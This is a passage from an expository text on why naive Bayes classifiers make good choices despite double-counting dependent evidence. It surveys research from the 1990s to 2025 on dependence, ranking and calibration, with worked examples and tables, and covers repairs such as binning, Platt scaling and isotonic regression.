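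Rare cases can still be the important ones. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but always cause harm together, so doctors avoid prescribing both. 40% of patients take only the first, 40% take only the second, 19% take neither and 1% take both. For a patient on both drugs, the score for harm is 0.01 and the score for no harm is 0.99 × (0.40/0.99)², or about 0.16. Naive Bayes therefore gives a 6% probability of harm to patients who are certain to be harmed. It misses all of them, even though its overall accuracy is 99%.

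### Eight features out of 25

Naive Bayes also has limits that more data cannot remove. The logarithm of its score is a sum of separate weights, so with yes-or-no features it can only learn rules that a weighted sum can express. It cannot learn the rule "exactly one of these two features is present", for example. Domingos and Pazzani's classifier scored 46.1% on a version of this problem with six irrelevant features added, which is no better than tossing a coin.

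Naive Bayes doesn't learn every rule that a weighted sum can express. An m-of-n concept is true when at least m of n features are present. Naive Bayes can learn the two-of-three rule, which Langley and Sage used, but Domingos and Pazzani found that it fails on the eight-of-25 rule. After training on every possible combination of the 25 features, it answers "true" whenever six or more are present, so it is wrong about every case with six or seven.

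Their formulas give the details. The concept is true for 97.8% of combinations, so the prior odds are 45 to 1 in favour. A feature is present in 50.5% of the true cases and 26.2% of the false ones. Multiplying everything together gives these results:

| Features present | Naive Bayes odds for "true" | Reported probability | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 to 1 | 29% | false |
| 6 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | false |
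| 7 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | false |
| 8 | 9.7 to 1 | 91% | true |
| 9 | 27.8 to 1 | 97% | true |

The classifier is still 98% accurate, because cases with six or seven features make up only 2% of all combinations. But always answering "true" would be almost as accurate, because those cases make up 91% of the combinations for which the concept is false.

The classifier still ranks the cases perfectly. Each extra feature multiplies the odds by about 2.9, so any case with eight features scores higher than any case with seven, and the AUC is 1. The errors come only from the cut-off, and the classifier would make none if it answered "true" at odds of 5 to 1 instead of at even odds.

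Domingos and Pazzani made this repair by adding a constant to the score of one class, choosing the constant that gave the best accuracy on the training data. In preliminary experiments, the repair produced 100% accuracy on every m-of-n concept with fewer than 18 features. On a real mushroom data set, it raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

This repair requires cases with known answers, because we can't tell from the scores alone that the line belongs at 5 to 1. We don't have such cases for a one-off question.

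### Bias, variance and the side of one half

The theorem explains how naive Bayes can match the best possible choice, but not why it should beat programs that can represent dependence. Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, explained this in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality* (1997) by separating two kinds of error in an estimated probability. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate over many training samples. Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next.

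For squared error, the two simply add up: the expected squared error of the estimate is the bias squared plus the variance. For choosing between two classes, what matters is whether the estimate falls on the same side of one half as the truth. Suppose the true probability is above one half, and that over many samples the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing the less probable class is then:

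$$\tilde{\Phi}\left(\frac{m - 1/2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ̃(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The formula depends on the true probability only through whether it is above or below one half. In the following three invented estimators, the true probability is 60%.

| Estimator | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Chance of the wrong choice |
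|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but steady | 90% | 5 points | 0.093 | almost 0 |
| Unbiased but erratic | 60% | 15 points | 0.023 | 25% |
| Slightly low but steady | 45% | 5 points | 0.025 | 84% |

The overconfident estimator has by far the worst probabilities but makes the best choices. The erratic estimator and the third one have about equally good probabilities, but the third is wrong more than three times as often. More data would help the erratic estimator, since its mean is on the right side and its standard deviation would shrink. More data would make the third estimator worse, and with unlimited data it would choose wrongly every time. The same happens when double counting has put the wrong hypothesis first.

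Naive Bayes has a large bias whenever its assumption fails, but its variance is low because it estimates so few numbers. Flexible programs tend to have low bias but high variance. Domingos and Pazzani compared the two on artificial problems defined by sets of rules, averaging the results over 100 random problems for each combination of sample size and number of features. The flexible program was a version of C4.5 that turns its trees into rules, which suits these problems much better than naive Bayes does. With unlimited data it would reach 100% accuracy, while naive Bayes would still be wrong in 30% to 35% of cases. Yet naive Bayes was more accurate with samples of up to about 1,000 examples, and its advantage extended to larger samples when there were more features. This supports the suspicion from the hospital studies that the benefit of estimating fewer frequencies can outweigh the harm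 from some double counting.

Double counting pushes probabilities away from one half, which fits badly with one feature of Friedman's account of naive Bayes. He describes the method's bias as "over-smoothing", meaning that its estimates are pulled towards the average, which is one half when the classes are equally common. An estimate pulled towards one half stays on the correct side of it, so over-smoothing would explain the method's good choices.

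He reasons that multiplying separate frequencies spreads probability over more combinations than really occur. This happens even when B is a copy of A, because the product assigns some probability to cases with A present and B absent, which never occur. In the cases that do occur, however, naive Bayes squares the ratio for A, which makes the reported probability more extreme. The smoothing he describes fits the vault with ten keys, where 100% became 50.3%, much better than it fits the duplicated feature. His formula covers both, since it only requires the average estimate to be on the right side.

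Counting every item of evidence twice does not protect a choice, although the formula might suggest that overconfidence does so by moving the mean further from one half. If the prior odds are even, double counting doubles both the estimated log-odds and their fluctuations from sample to sample, so the choice stays the same in every sample.

Friedman's derivation covers only two classes and uses the normal distribution as an approximation. He also considered adding a constant to the estimate, much as Domingos and Pazzani did for m-of-n concepts, and noted that for naive Bayes this amounts to changing the prior probabilities. He thought this adjustment could help a great deal, but the right constant usually has to be found by testing on data.

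### Joining the wrong pair

Domingos and Pazzani compared two ways of choosing a pair of features to join and treat as one. The first is to join the two most dependent features, which would be the obvious repair if dependence is what makes naive Bayes inaccurate. Norusis and Jacquez did this with clusters of symptoms. The second, a method of Pazzani's, does not use dependence to choose the pair. It estimates the classifier's accuracy with each possible pair joined, by leaving out each training case in turn and predicting it from the others, and keeps the pair that gives the highest accuracy.

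Both methods solved the "exactly one of two" problem completely by joining the two relevant features. Their results differed on real data, and the table shows the three data sets where the difference was statistically significant after a single join.

| Data set | Plain naive Bayes | Most dependent pair joined | Pair with best estimated accuracy joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 86.8% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
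| Glass | 41.7% | 42.6% | 48.9% |
| Mushroom | 94.0% | 93.4% | 97.4% |

Choosing by estimated accuracy was not significantly worse than choosing by dependence on any data set. When Domingos and Pazzani let both methods keep joining pairs, they gave the dependence method an unfair advantage by stopping it at whatever threshold worked best on the test data. It still did worse on the same three data sets. On the chess data they also tried every possible pair. Dependence within a pair explained 0.6% of the variation in accuracy after joining it, while estimated accuracy explained 49.7%.

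They then built an example of how this can happen. It has six features, and the answer is "yes" when at least two of features 1, 5 and 6 and at least two of features 2, 3 and 4 are present. Feature 1 is present half the time. Each other feature k copies feature 1 with probability 1/k and is otherwise random. The overlap is therefore greatest between features 1 and 2 and smallest between features 5 and 6.

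Plain naive Bayes was right 92.8% of the time. Joining features 1 and 2 reduced this to 90.1%, while joining 5 and 6 raised it to 96.9%. The main obstacle was that no weighted sum can express this rule. Joining 5 and 6 helped more with this problem than removing the largest overlap did.

Attempts to model dependence more fully had similar problems. In *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (1997), Nir Friedman, Dan Geiger and Moises Goldszmidt asked whether less restrictive assumptions could improve on naive Bayes. According to Domingos and Pazzani, networks free to represent any dependence tended to be no more accurate and were sometimes much less accurate. The best results came from letting each feature depend on the class and at most one other feature.

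All these comparisons counted only correct choices. Joining features 1 and 2 made the choices worse, but it also removed the largest piece of double counting and may have brought the reported probabilities closer to the truth. Domingos and Pazzani didn't check this, and left measuring calibration to later researchers.

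## When dependence changes the order: results from 2001 to 2025

Domingos and Pazzani proved that wrong probabilities don't affect a choice as long as the right hypothesis still gets the higher score. They didn't explain why it so often does when the evidence is dependent, and Zhang (2004), in *The Optimality of Naive Bayes*, called their explanation "superficial" for this reason. In his example, the true probability of a hypothesis is 90% and naive Bayes gives it 60%, so the choice is still right. Their proof doesn't explain why dependence would lower the estimate only to 60% and not to 40%, which would reverse the choice.

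### The dependence factor

Zhang's answer is a single number for each case, here called the dependence factor F, which turns the odds that naive Bayes reports into the true odds:

$$\text{true odds} = \text{naive odds} \times F$$

For two items of evidence, the factor is:

$$F = \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid H)} \Bigg/ \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not-}H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

The left fraction is how many times more probable the first item makes the second when H is true, and the right fraction is the same quantity when H is false. With more items, F is a product of such ratios, one for each item that depends on others.

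In the Mrs White example, the second witness copies the first, so the second accusation is certain once the first is made. Copying raises its probability from 60% to 100% if she is guilty, a factor of 1.67, and from 20% to 100% if she is innocent, a factor of 5. F is therefore 1.67/5, or one third, which reduces the naive odds of 9 to 1 to the true odds of 3 to 1. Copying makes agreement more likely under both hypotheses, but by a larger factor under the one that made an accusation less likely. Naive Bayes treats the accusations as independent, so it counts the low probability of an accusation under innocence twice.

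The choice changes only if F moves the odds from one side of 1 to the other. In Zhang's example the true odds are 9 to 1 and the naive odds are 1.5 to 1, so F is 6. With the same true odds, F would have to be above 9 for naive Bayes to choose wrongly. For the five newspaper articles about one test, F is 1/81, a large correction, but the naive odds were 243 to 1, so the corrected odds still favor the same hypothesis by 3 to 1.

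Zhang's equation holds for any data because F is defined as the ratio between the two odds, so the equation can't show that wrong choices are rare. It does show that the strength of the dependence matters less than which way the dependence shifts the odds in a particular case and how far that case is from even odds.

### Dependence that does no harm

F can equal 1 even when items depend strongly on each other, for example when the dependence is the same under both hypotheses. Suppose each of two symptoms occurs in 40% of patients with a disease and 20% of patients without it. If the symptoms were independent within each group, they would occur together in 16% and 4% of patients. Suppose they actually occur together in 24% and 6%, which is 1.5 times the rate under independence in both groups. The true likelihood ratio for a patient with both symptoms is 24/6, or 4. Naive Bayes multiplies the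 likelihood ratios for each symptom, 40/20 and 40/20, and also gets 4.

This works only for patients with both symptoms. For a patient with just one, the same numbers give a true ratio of 1.14 and a naive ratio of 1.5, so F is 0.76. Naive Bayes can therefore get some cases in a dataset exactly right and exaggerate others.

Dependences can also cancel each other, but this requires about as much repetition on one side as on the other. Suppose someone starts at even odds and reads two articles about a test that favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1, then two about another test that counts equally strongly against it. The first pair has a factor of one third and the second a factor of 3. These multiply to 1, so the reader correctly ends at even odds. But if he then reads a third article about the favourable test, he will put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour, although the evidence is still evenly balanced.

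### Ten measurements with a shared error

Zhang also worked out the case of two normally distributed features, and the calculation extends easily to n of them. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, a mean of δ/2 if H is true and a mean of −δ/2 if H is false. Any two measurements have the same correlation r under either hypothesis. All the measurements are equally strong, so only their sum S matters. The mean of S is nδ/2 or −nδ/2. Its variance contains a 1 for each measurement and an r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

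$$\text{Var}(S) = n + n(n-1)r = n\,[1 + (n-1)r]$$

For a normal quantity whose two possible means lie equally far on either side of zero, the log-likelihood ratio is the observed value times the difference between the means, divided by the variance. The true log-likelihood ratio is therefore:

$$L_{\text{true}} = \frac{n\delta \, S}{n\,[1+(n-1)r]} = \frac{\delta S}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Naive Bayes leaves out the correlations, so it uses a variance of n and gets δS. Its log-likelihood ratio is too large by exactly this factor:

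$$\frac{L_{\text{naive}}}{L_{\text{true}}} = 1 + (n-1)r$$

With ten measurements and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Evidence that naive Bayes puts at 1000 to 1 has a true strength of the 3.7th root of 1000, or about 6.5 to 1. With even prior odds, naive Bayes gives a probability of 99.9% when the correct probability is 87%. The next table shows the true strength of evidence that naive Bayes puts at 1000 to 1.

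| Measurements | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 534 to 1 | 203 to 1 | 75 to 1 |
| 5 | 139 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 38 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 11 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

A weak correlation has a large effect when there are many items, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. At a correlation of 0.3, ten measurements are worth 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. At a correlation of 1, the factor is n, as with the newspapers.

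When all the measurements are equally strong and equally correlated, naive Bayes multiplies every case's log-likelihood ratio by the same constant, so the order of the cases and the AUC don't change. If the prior odds are even, every choice is also right, and double counting harms only confidence.

### When the weaker measurement should count against

Now take two measurements of unequal strength. Let d₁ be the distance between the two means of the stronger measurement, in standard deviations, and d₂ the same distance for the weaker one. Naive Bayes weights the measurements by d₁ and d₂. Zhang's equations give the correct weights:

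$$w_1 = \frac{d_1 - r d_2}{1-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{d_2 - r d_1}{1-r^2}$$

When r reaches d₂/d₁, the weaker measurement's correct weight is zero. Above that value, the weight is negative, so a high reading should count against the hypothesis even though it would count in favour on its own.

Suppose a disease raises the results of two blood tests, one strongly and one slightly, and old age raises both. The weaker test then mostly reflects the patient's age. If its result is high, age probably explains part of the high result on the stronger test, so the case for the disease is weaker than it looked from the stronger test alone.

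In the next table, the stronger measurement has a distance of 2 and the weaker one a distance of 1. The stronger measurement alone has an AUC of 0.921.

| Correlation | Naive weight of the weaker measurement | Correct weight | AUC of naive Bayes | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.921 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −1.67 | 0.892 | 0.943 |

At a correlation of 0.8, naive Bayes ranks patients worse with both measurements than with the stronger one alone. With even prior odds, it chooses correctly 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the stronger measurement alone and 87% for the correct weights.

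### A prior between one count and two

With prior odds of 1 to 9, counting one test five times led the newspaper reader to the wrong hypothesis. Counting evidence just twice can have the same effect. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct odds are 4 to 10, a probability of 29%. Someone who counts the evidence twice multiplies by 16 instead, gets odds of 16 to 10, or 62%, and chooses the wrong hypothesis.

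The prior is −10 decibans and the evidence is 6, which is too little to overcome it. Counting the evidence twice gives 12, which is enough. In general, counting evidence k times reverses the choice only when the prior opposes the evidence and has a magnitude between the evidence's true weight and k times that weight.

The same thing can happen with the ten correlated measurements. If they appear to favour a hypothesis by 1000 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 20, naive Bayes gives that hypothesis a probability of 98%. The evidence favours it by only 6.5 to 1, so the correct probability is 24%.

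If every patient has the same prior odds, a program that counts all its evidence twice still ranks the patients correctly. Only the cut-off is in the wrong place, as in the eight-of-25 problem.

### Dependence that causes too little confidence

The factor 1 + (n − 1)r is below 1 when r is negative. Two equally strong measurements with a correlation of −0.5 have a factor of one half, so when naive Bayes gives a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, the correct ratio is 100 to 1. This can happen when one instrument tends to read too high whenever the other reads too low, since the errors then largely cancel in the sum.

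Positive correlation has the same effect when the hypothesis moves the two measurements in opposite directions. Suppose someone weighs two parcels on the same day to find out which is heavier, using a scale that reads too high on some days and too low on others. The shared error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, but naive Bayes treats the errors as independent. Its log-likelihood ratio is 1 − r times the true one, where r is the correlation between the errors. If r is 0.8, naive Bayes gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 when the true ratio is 32 to 1.

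Zhang proved that naive Bayes still chooses correctly in this case if the means under the two hypotheses mirror each other. His theorem also requires the covariance to be larger than the variance, which is impossible when both features have the same variance. This is probably a slip, since the result holds whenever the covariance is smaller than the variance.

The two coins that give no evidence separately are the extreme case. If they match 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% of the time under the other, a match favors the first hypothesis by 9 to 1. Naive Bayes ignores the match, so F is 9.

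So dependence alone doesn't determine whether naive Bayes is too confident or not confident enough. Kupervasser, in *The Mysterious Optimality of Naive Bayes*, used this uncertainty to defend the method. He considered someone who knows what each item of evidence shows separately but not how the items are correlated, and who regards every possible pattern of correlation as equally likely. He argued that naive Bayes gives this person the probability with the smallest expected squared error, because the possible patterns average out to independence. The defence fails once the person learns that the items share a source, such as five articles describing one test, because they then know which way the error goes.

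### How often the choice flips

The formulas show when naive Bayes chooses wrongly but not how common such cases are. Researchers tried to find out by generating random problems and comparing naive Bayes with the best possible classifier.

Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar (2001), in *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance*, generated 500 problems with two equally common classes and two features, each with ten possible values. They started with the first feature completely determining the second, then added noise until the two were independent within each class. Naive Bayes made the best possible choices at both extremes and did worst at intermediate noise levels, though its average error rate only ranged from 33.6% to 34.8%.

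Rish and her colleagues were surprised that naive Bayes made perfect choices with fully determined features, but this follows from counting the same evidence twice. If each value of the first feature goes with exactly one value of the second, both have the same likelihood ratio, and naive Bayes squares it. Squaring leaves a ratio on the same side of 1, so with even prior odds the choice stays right. Their proof assumes equal priors for every class, and the example with prior odds of 1 to 10 shows why it needs that assumption. Naive Bayes also double counts the most when features are fully determined, but the researchers measured only errors of choice, so their results don't show how overconfident it was there.

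A companion report, *An Analysis of Naive Bayes Classifier on Low-Entropy Distributions* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001), studied problems in which one combination of features is overwhelmingly common. If that combination has probability 1 − ε within a class, the naive product differs from the true probability of any combination by at most nε, where n is the number of features. In their simulations, the errors of naive Bayes disappeared as ε approached zero.

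This guarantee is weaker than it looks for rare events. Suppose two alarms each go off on 1% of ordinary days, and always together. The true chance that both go off on an ordinary day is 1%, but the naive product is 0.01%. The difference is less than one percentage point, well within the bound, but the estimate is too small by a factor of 100. Likelihood ratios depend on such factors, so someone who hears both alarms could greatly overestimate the evidence that something is wrong.

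### Signs of disease in cattle

Kuncheva (2006), in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features*, asked how much dependence Naive Bayes can tolerate. The question came from a veterinary problem with no data set. Experts had estimated how often each sign occurs in cattle with and without BSE, a fatal brain disease, but nobody had recorded how often the signs occur together, so Naive Bayes was the only reasonable option.

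She proved that with two yes-or-no signs and even prior odds, naive Bayes always chooses correctly if the signs have the same covariance under both hypotheses. The covariance is the probability that both signs are present minus the product of their separate probabilities. The naive product equals the true probability minus the covariance for an animal with both signs or neither, and the true probability plus the covariance for an animal with just one. When the covariances are equal, the probabilities under both hypotheses shift by the same amount, so the larger one stays larger.

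The odds still change. If the true probabilities of seeing both signs are 30% under one hypothesis and 20% under the other, and the covariance is 10 percentage points under each, naive Bayes uses 20% and 10%. With equal priors, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 2:1. With unequal priors, the choice can change too, because the two equal shifts are multiplied by different priors.

Kuncheva then generated 10,000 random problems of each kind. For two signs the prior odds varied, and for three signs they were even.

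| Signs | Covariances | Problems with at least one wrong choice | Average extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | equal | 13% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 2 | unrestricted | 32% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 3 | equal | 57% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 3 | unrestricted | 92% | 5.6 percentage points |

Most of the three-sign problems contained a wrong choice, but these errors lowered average accuracy only slightly because many involved rare combinations of signs or near ties. In her counterexample for three signs, the true probability of one hypothesis was 48.7% and naive Bayes gave it 53.0%. Random problems are a harsh test because real evidence has more structure than numbers drawn at random.

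Kuncheva also tested Zhang's idea that how dependence is spread over the classes matters more than its strength. She measured how far the true probabilities in each class were from the naive ones. Naive Bayes did no better when this distance was similar in both classes, and she concluded there was "little evidence" for his view. But equal covariances are also a form of even spread, and they clearly helped. Whether even spread helps depends on how one measures dependence, and researchers have no agreed measure for more than two features.

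She overstated how well naive Bayes works when she remarked that it finds the right boundary between any two normal distributions with equal covariances. The two blood tests of unequal strength have equal covariances, but naive Bayes gets their boundary wrong.

*Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features* (Kuncheva and Hoare, 2008) gives an upper limit on the error naive Bayes adds when two binary signs are independent under one hypothesis but not the other. With even prior odds, naive Bayes can choose the wrong hypothesis for at most three of the four combinations of signs. A wrong choice is possible only where a combination's true probabilities under the two hypotheses differ by less than the size of the covariance, and it adds half that difference to the error rate. The total added error therefore can't exceed 1.5 times the size of the covariance,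 so a covariance of 0.02 can add at most 3 percentage points.

They also checked whether dependence was related to accuracy in 23 real data sets. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.23 with the strongest dependence between any two features and 0.06 with the average dependence. An entropy measure that Rish had proposed as a better predictor did no better, at −0.22. The difference in dependence between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.72, so naive Bayes tended to be more accurate when this difference was larger. They had found the opposite for two features. Kuncheva and Hoare suggest that this measure mostly reflects how easily any classifier could tell the classes apart. None of these correlations isolates the harm from dependence, because accuracy also depends on how hard the problem is.

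### The order of cases, and the places below first

Zhang and Su (2004), in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, asked whether naive Bayes also ranks cases well. On 15 data sets its average AUC was 0.904, compared with 0.853 for C4.4, a decision-tree program designed for ranking. It was significantly better on eight data sets and worse on four. They also proved that it ranks cases perfectly on every m-of-n problem, including those where it often picks the wrong class. They conjectured that inaccurate probabilities harm ranking less than they harm classification.

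Double counting seems to preserve the ranking when it stretches every score alike, but uneven duplication can change the order. Suppose symptom A has a likelihood ratio of 3 when present and 1/3 when absent, and symptom C has ratios of 5 and 1/5. With even prior odds, a patient with only C has odds of 1.67 to 1 and should rank above a patient with only A, who has odds of 0.6 to 1. If a program counts A twice, the odds fall to 0.56 to 1 for the patient with C and rise to 1.8 to 1 for the patient with A, which reverses their order. The AUC falls from 0.903 to 0.875. Zhang and Su proved a result for complete duplicates, but it covers only cases in which every feature has the value that is more common in the positive class, and it assumes that all cases are equally common.

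When there are more than two hypotheses, ranking the most probable one first is little evidence that naive Bayes has ordered the others correctly. Zero-one loss depends only on which hypothesis comes first, and as Kuncheva notes, the order of the others doesn't affect whether naive Bayes is optimal. The next example has three hypotheses with equal prior probabilities and two independent items of evidence.

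| | Hypothesis X | Hypothesis Y | Hypothesis Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first item | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of the second item | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Correct result | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Result if the first item counts twice | 87% | 5% | 8% |

X comes first either way, but Y and Z change places. A doctor who treats only the most likely disease would not notice, but one deciding what to test for next would pick the wrong disease. Each pair of hypotheses has its own odds and its own dependence factor. Five hypotheses form ten pairs, and only four include the top hypothesis, so an error has more chances to change the order below first place.

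### How much overlap a choice can survive

In practice, people seldom know the dependence factor. In *Robustness quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) proposed a way to judge a prediction without it. They ask how much a model's probabilities can change before its prediction changes. A prediction that stays the same under large changes is reliable even if the model is quite wrong, and nobody has to estimate how wrong it is.

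They used naive Bayes as their main test case and compared robustness measures with the usual measures of uncertainty, the simplest of which is one minus the probability of the predicted class. The usual measures became less useful when the training set was small or when the new cases came from a different population. The robustness measures kept working well in those situations and also worked well under normal conditions.

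Detavernier and De Bock vary the probabilities in general, but the same question can be asked about overlap alone. If ten equally strong measurements seem to favour a hypothesis by 1000 to 1, the formula for the normal case gives the correlation at which the hypothesis stops being the more likely one.

| Prior odds | Odds that naive Bayes reports | Correlation that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|
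| 1 to 2 | 500 to 1 | above 0.99 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 to 1 | above 0.22 |
| 1 to 20 | 50 to 1 | above 0.15 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 to 1 | above 0.06 |

With prior odds of 1 to 2, the correct choice stays the same under almost any overlap in the evidence, so we don't need to know the exact correlation. But even a slight correlation reverses it when the prior odds are 1 to 100, although naive Bayes still gives a probability of 91%.

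Naive Bayes can give a very misleading probability even when accounting for dependence would not change its choice. In the first row, with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen hypothesis is still the most probable, but its probability is 64%, while naive Bayes gives 99.8%.

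## Measuring and repairing the overconfidence, 2000 to 2026

Researchers can check whether a classifier is overconfident by comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes of enough cases, even if they don't know the dependence factor of each case. They can then use the difference to correct later probabilities. From about 2000, machine learning researchers did both for naive Bayes.

### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

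Researchers usually make the comparison with a reliability diagram. They sort the cases into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, they plot the share of cases in which the hypothesis was true against the average stated probability. If the method is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. An overconfident method produces points below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

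Double counting produces a recognisable calibration curve. If the prior odds are even and a program counts every item of evidence three times, it reports the cube of the correct odds. The observed frequency therefore corresponds to the cube root of the stated odds.

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 18% | 32% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 68% | 82% |

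The curve through these points is steep at both ends and nearly flat in the middle. It is called an inverted sigmoid because an ordinary sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, has the opposite pattern.

A reliability diagram with ten bins can hide large errors. Naive Bayes often puts most cases into the first and last bins, and the last bin groups predictions of 91% with predictions of 99.9999%. If the model counted the same evidence three times, those predictions should have been 68% and 99%.

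### Longer stories, more extreme odds

Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (2000) gave evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Suppose a program sorts news stories by topic. Each word in a story multiplies the odds of a topic by the word's likelihood ratio, so the odds grow or shrink exponentially with the story's length. If the words favour a topic by a typical ratio of 1.1, then 100 words multiply the odds by about 14,000 and 200 words by about 190 million.

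This growth would be correct if every word added new information, but "grain" and "harvest" add little to a story that has already mentioned wheat.

Bennett tried to slow the growth with a family of curves that he fitted by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the known outcomes most probable. One way to slow it is to fit a sigmoid to the log-odds. If L is the log-odds from naive Bayes, the corrected probability is:

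$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aL + c)}}$$

A value of a below 1 shrinks all the log-odds by the same proportion, and c shifts them all up or down.

Such a correction can improve the probabilities and still make the choice of topic worse. It fits one curve with two parameters to all the stories, and if most of them are far from even odds, a curve that fits them well can cross 50% in the wrong place.

### Letters to past donors

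In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan's *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* used a charity's records of past donors, which had been the data for a 1998 contest. Each letter cost $0.68, and about 5% of the people donated. The charity needs accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking, because it should write to someone only if the probability of a donation times the likely amount is more than $0.68.

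Suppose someone has a 4% chance of giving a charity $20 if it sends them a letter. The letter is worth $0.80 on average, so the charity should send it. If naive Bayes puts the chance at 0.5%, the letter seems to be worth only $0.10. Ranking people by how likely they are to donate doesn't solve the problem, since a less likely donor might give more.

Zadrozny and Elkan repaired the probabilities by binning. They sorted the 95,412 people in the training data by their naive Bayes scores and divided them into ten groups of equal size. To estimate the probability that a new person would donate, they used the share of donors in the group that matched the person's score. Each group contained about 9,500 people and, on average, about 480 donors, so the shares were fairly reliable.

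Zadrozny and Elkan tested the method on another 96,367 people and then on a second contest data set, CoIL, for which they had no cost information. The true probabilities are unknown in real data, so they calculated the squared error between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. They also summed the errors for both classes, which doubles the figures.

| Method | Squared error, charity | Profit, charity | Squared error, CoIL |
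|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.1011 | $9,531 | 0.1341 |
| Naive Bayes with binning | 0.0953 | $14,642 | 0.1074 |
| Average rate for everyone | 0.0960 | $12,252 | 0.1119 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.1011 | $0 | 0.1190 |

On the charity data, plain naive Bayes had about the same squared error as a rule that nobody will donate, and on the CoIL data it had a larger one. Its profit was also lower than the $10,560 from writing to everyone. Binning raised the profit by more than half, but its squared error was only slightly lower than that of predicting the average donation rate for everyone. Donors are hard to predict from such records, so even good probabilities leave most of the error. The profit figures come from a single split of the data, which is why Zadrozny and Elkan added the second data set.

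Zadrozny and Elkan used lift to measure how well naive Bayes ranked potential donors. Lift is the share of donors among the highest-scoring people divided by the share among everyone. Naive Bayes had excellent lift on both the training and the test data, and binning barely changed it. But using its probabilities before binning to choose whom to write to earned the charity less than writing to everyone would have.

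### Why the ranking looks so good

In Zhang and Su's example, the true probabilities for two cases are 90% and 40%, and a classifier gives them 50% and 45%. Both estimates are poor, but their order is right.

Naive Bayes ranked cases better than a decision-tree program in their comparison partly because a tree gives the same probability to every case in the same leaf, so it can't rank those cases against each other. With n yes-or-no features, naive Bayes estimates only 2n + 1 numbers but can produce up to 2ⁿ different scores, so it has far fewer ties. Binning removes this advantage, since ten bins produce at most ten different probabilities.

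Zhang and Su also proved that naive Bayes ranks every conjunction perfectly, even when "yes" is so rare that naive Bayes never chooses it. The two drugs that are harmful only in combination are an example. Naive Bayes gives patients on both drugs a 6% probability of harm when the true probability is 100%, but it gives everyone else 0%. It therefore ranks the patients who will be harmed first, and anyone with records of enough past outcomes could correct the 6% by making naive Bayes more confident.

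### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana studied which kinds of error different repairs can correct and how much data each repair needs. They compared ten learning methods on eight problems, including medical data, particle physics and letter recognition. They trained every model on 4,000 cases, fitted the repairs on 1,000 others and tested the results on several thousand more.

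Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and its reliability diagrams had an inverted sigmoid shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute this to the independence assumption. By contrast, boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, were underconfident, and neural networks were well calibrated without any correction.

One of the two repairs was Platt scaling, which John Platt had designed for support vector machines, a method whose scores are not probabilities. It passes the score s through a sigmoid with two fitted numbers:

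$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{As + B}}$$

The other was isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all the mappings from score to probability that satisfy this, it finds the one with the smallest squared error. The table shows the method applied to eight invented patients, ordered by the probability naive Bayes gave them.

| Naive Bayes | 1% | 3% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |
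|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting value | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Final value | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Each patient's starting value is his or her own outcome. The second patient's 100% comes before the third patient's 0%, which breaks the rule, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 50%. The fourth patient's 0% is lower than that, so it joins the group and the average falls to 33%. The fifth and sixth patients' values are also in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 50%. The values now never fall from left to right, so the procedure stops.

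The mean squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.15. Assigning every patient a probability of 50% would give 0.25, slightly better than the original figure.

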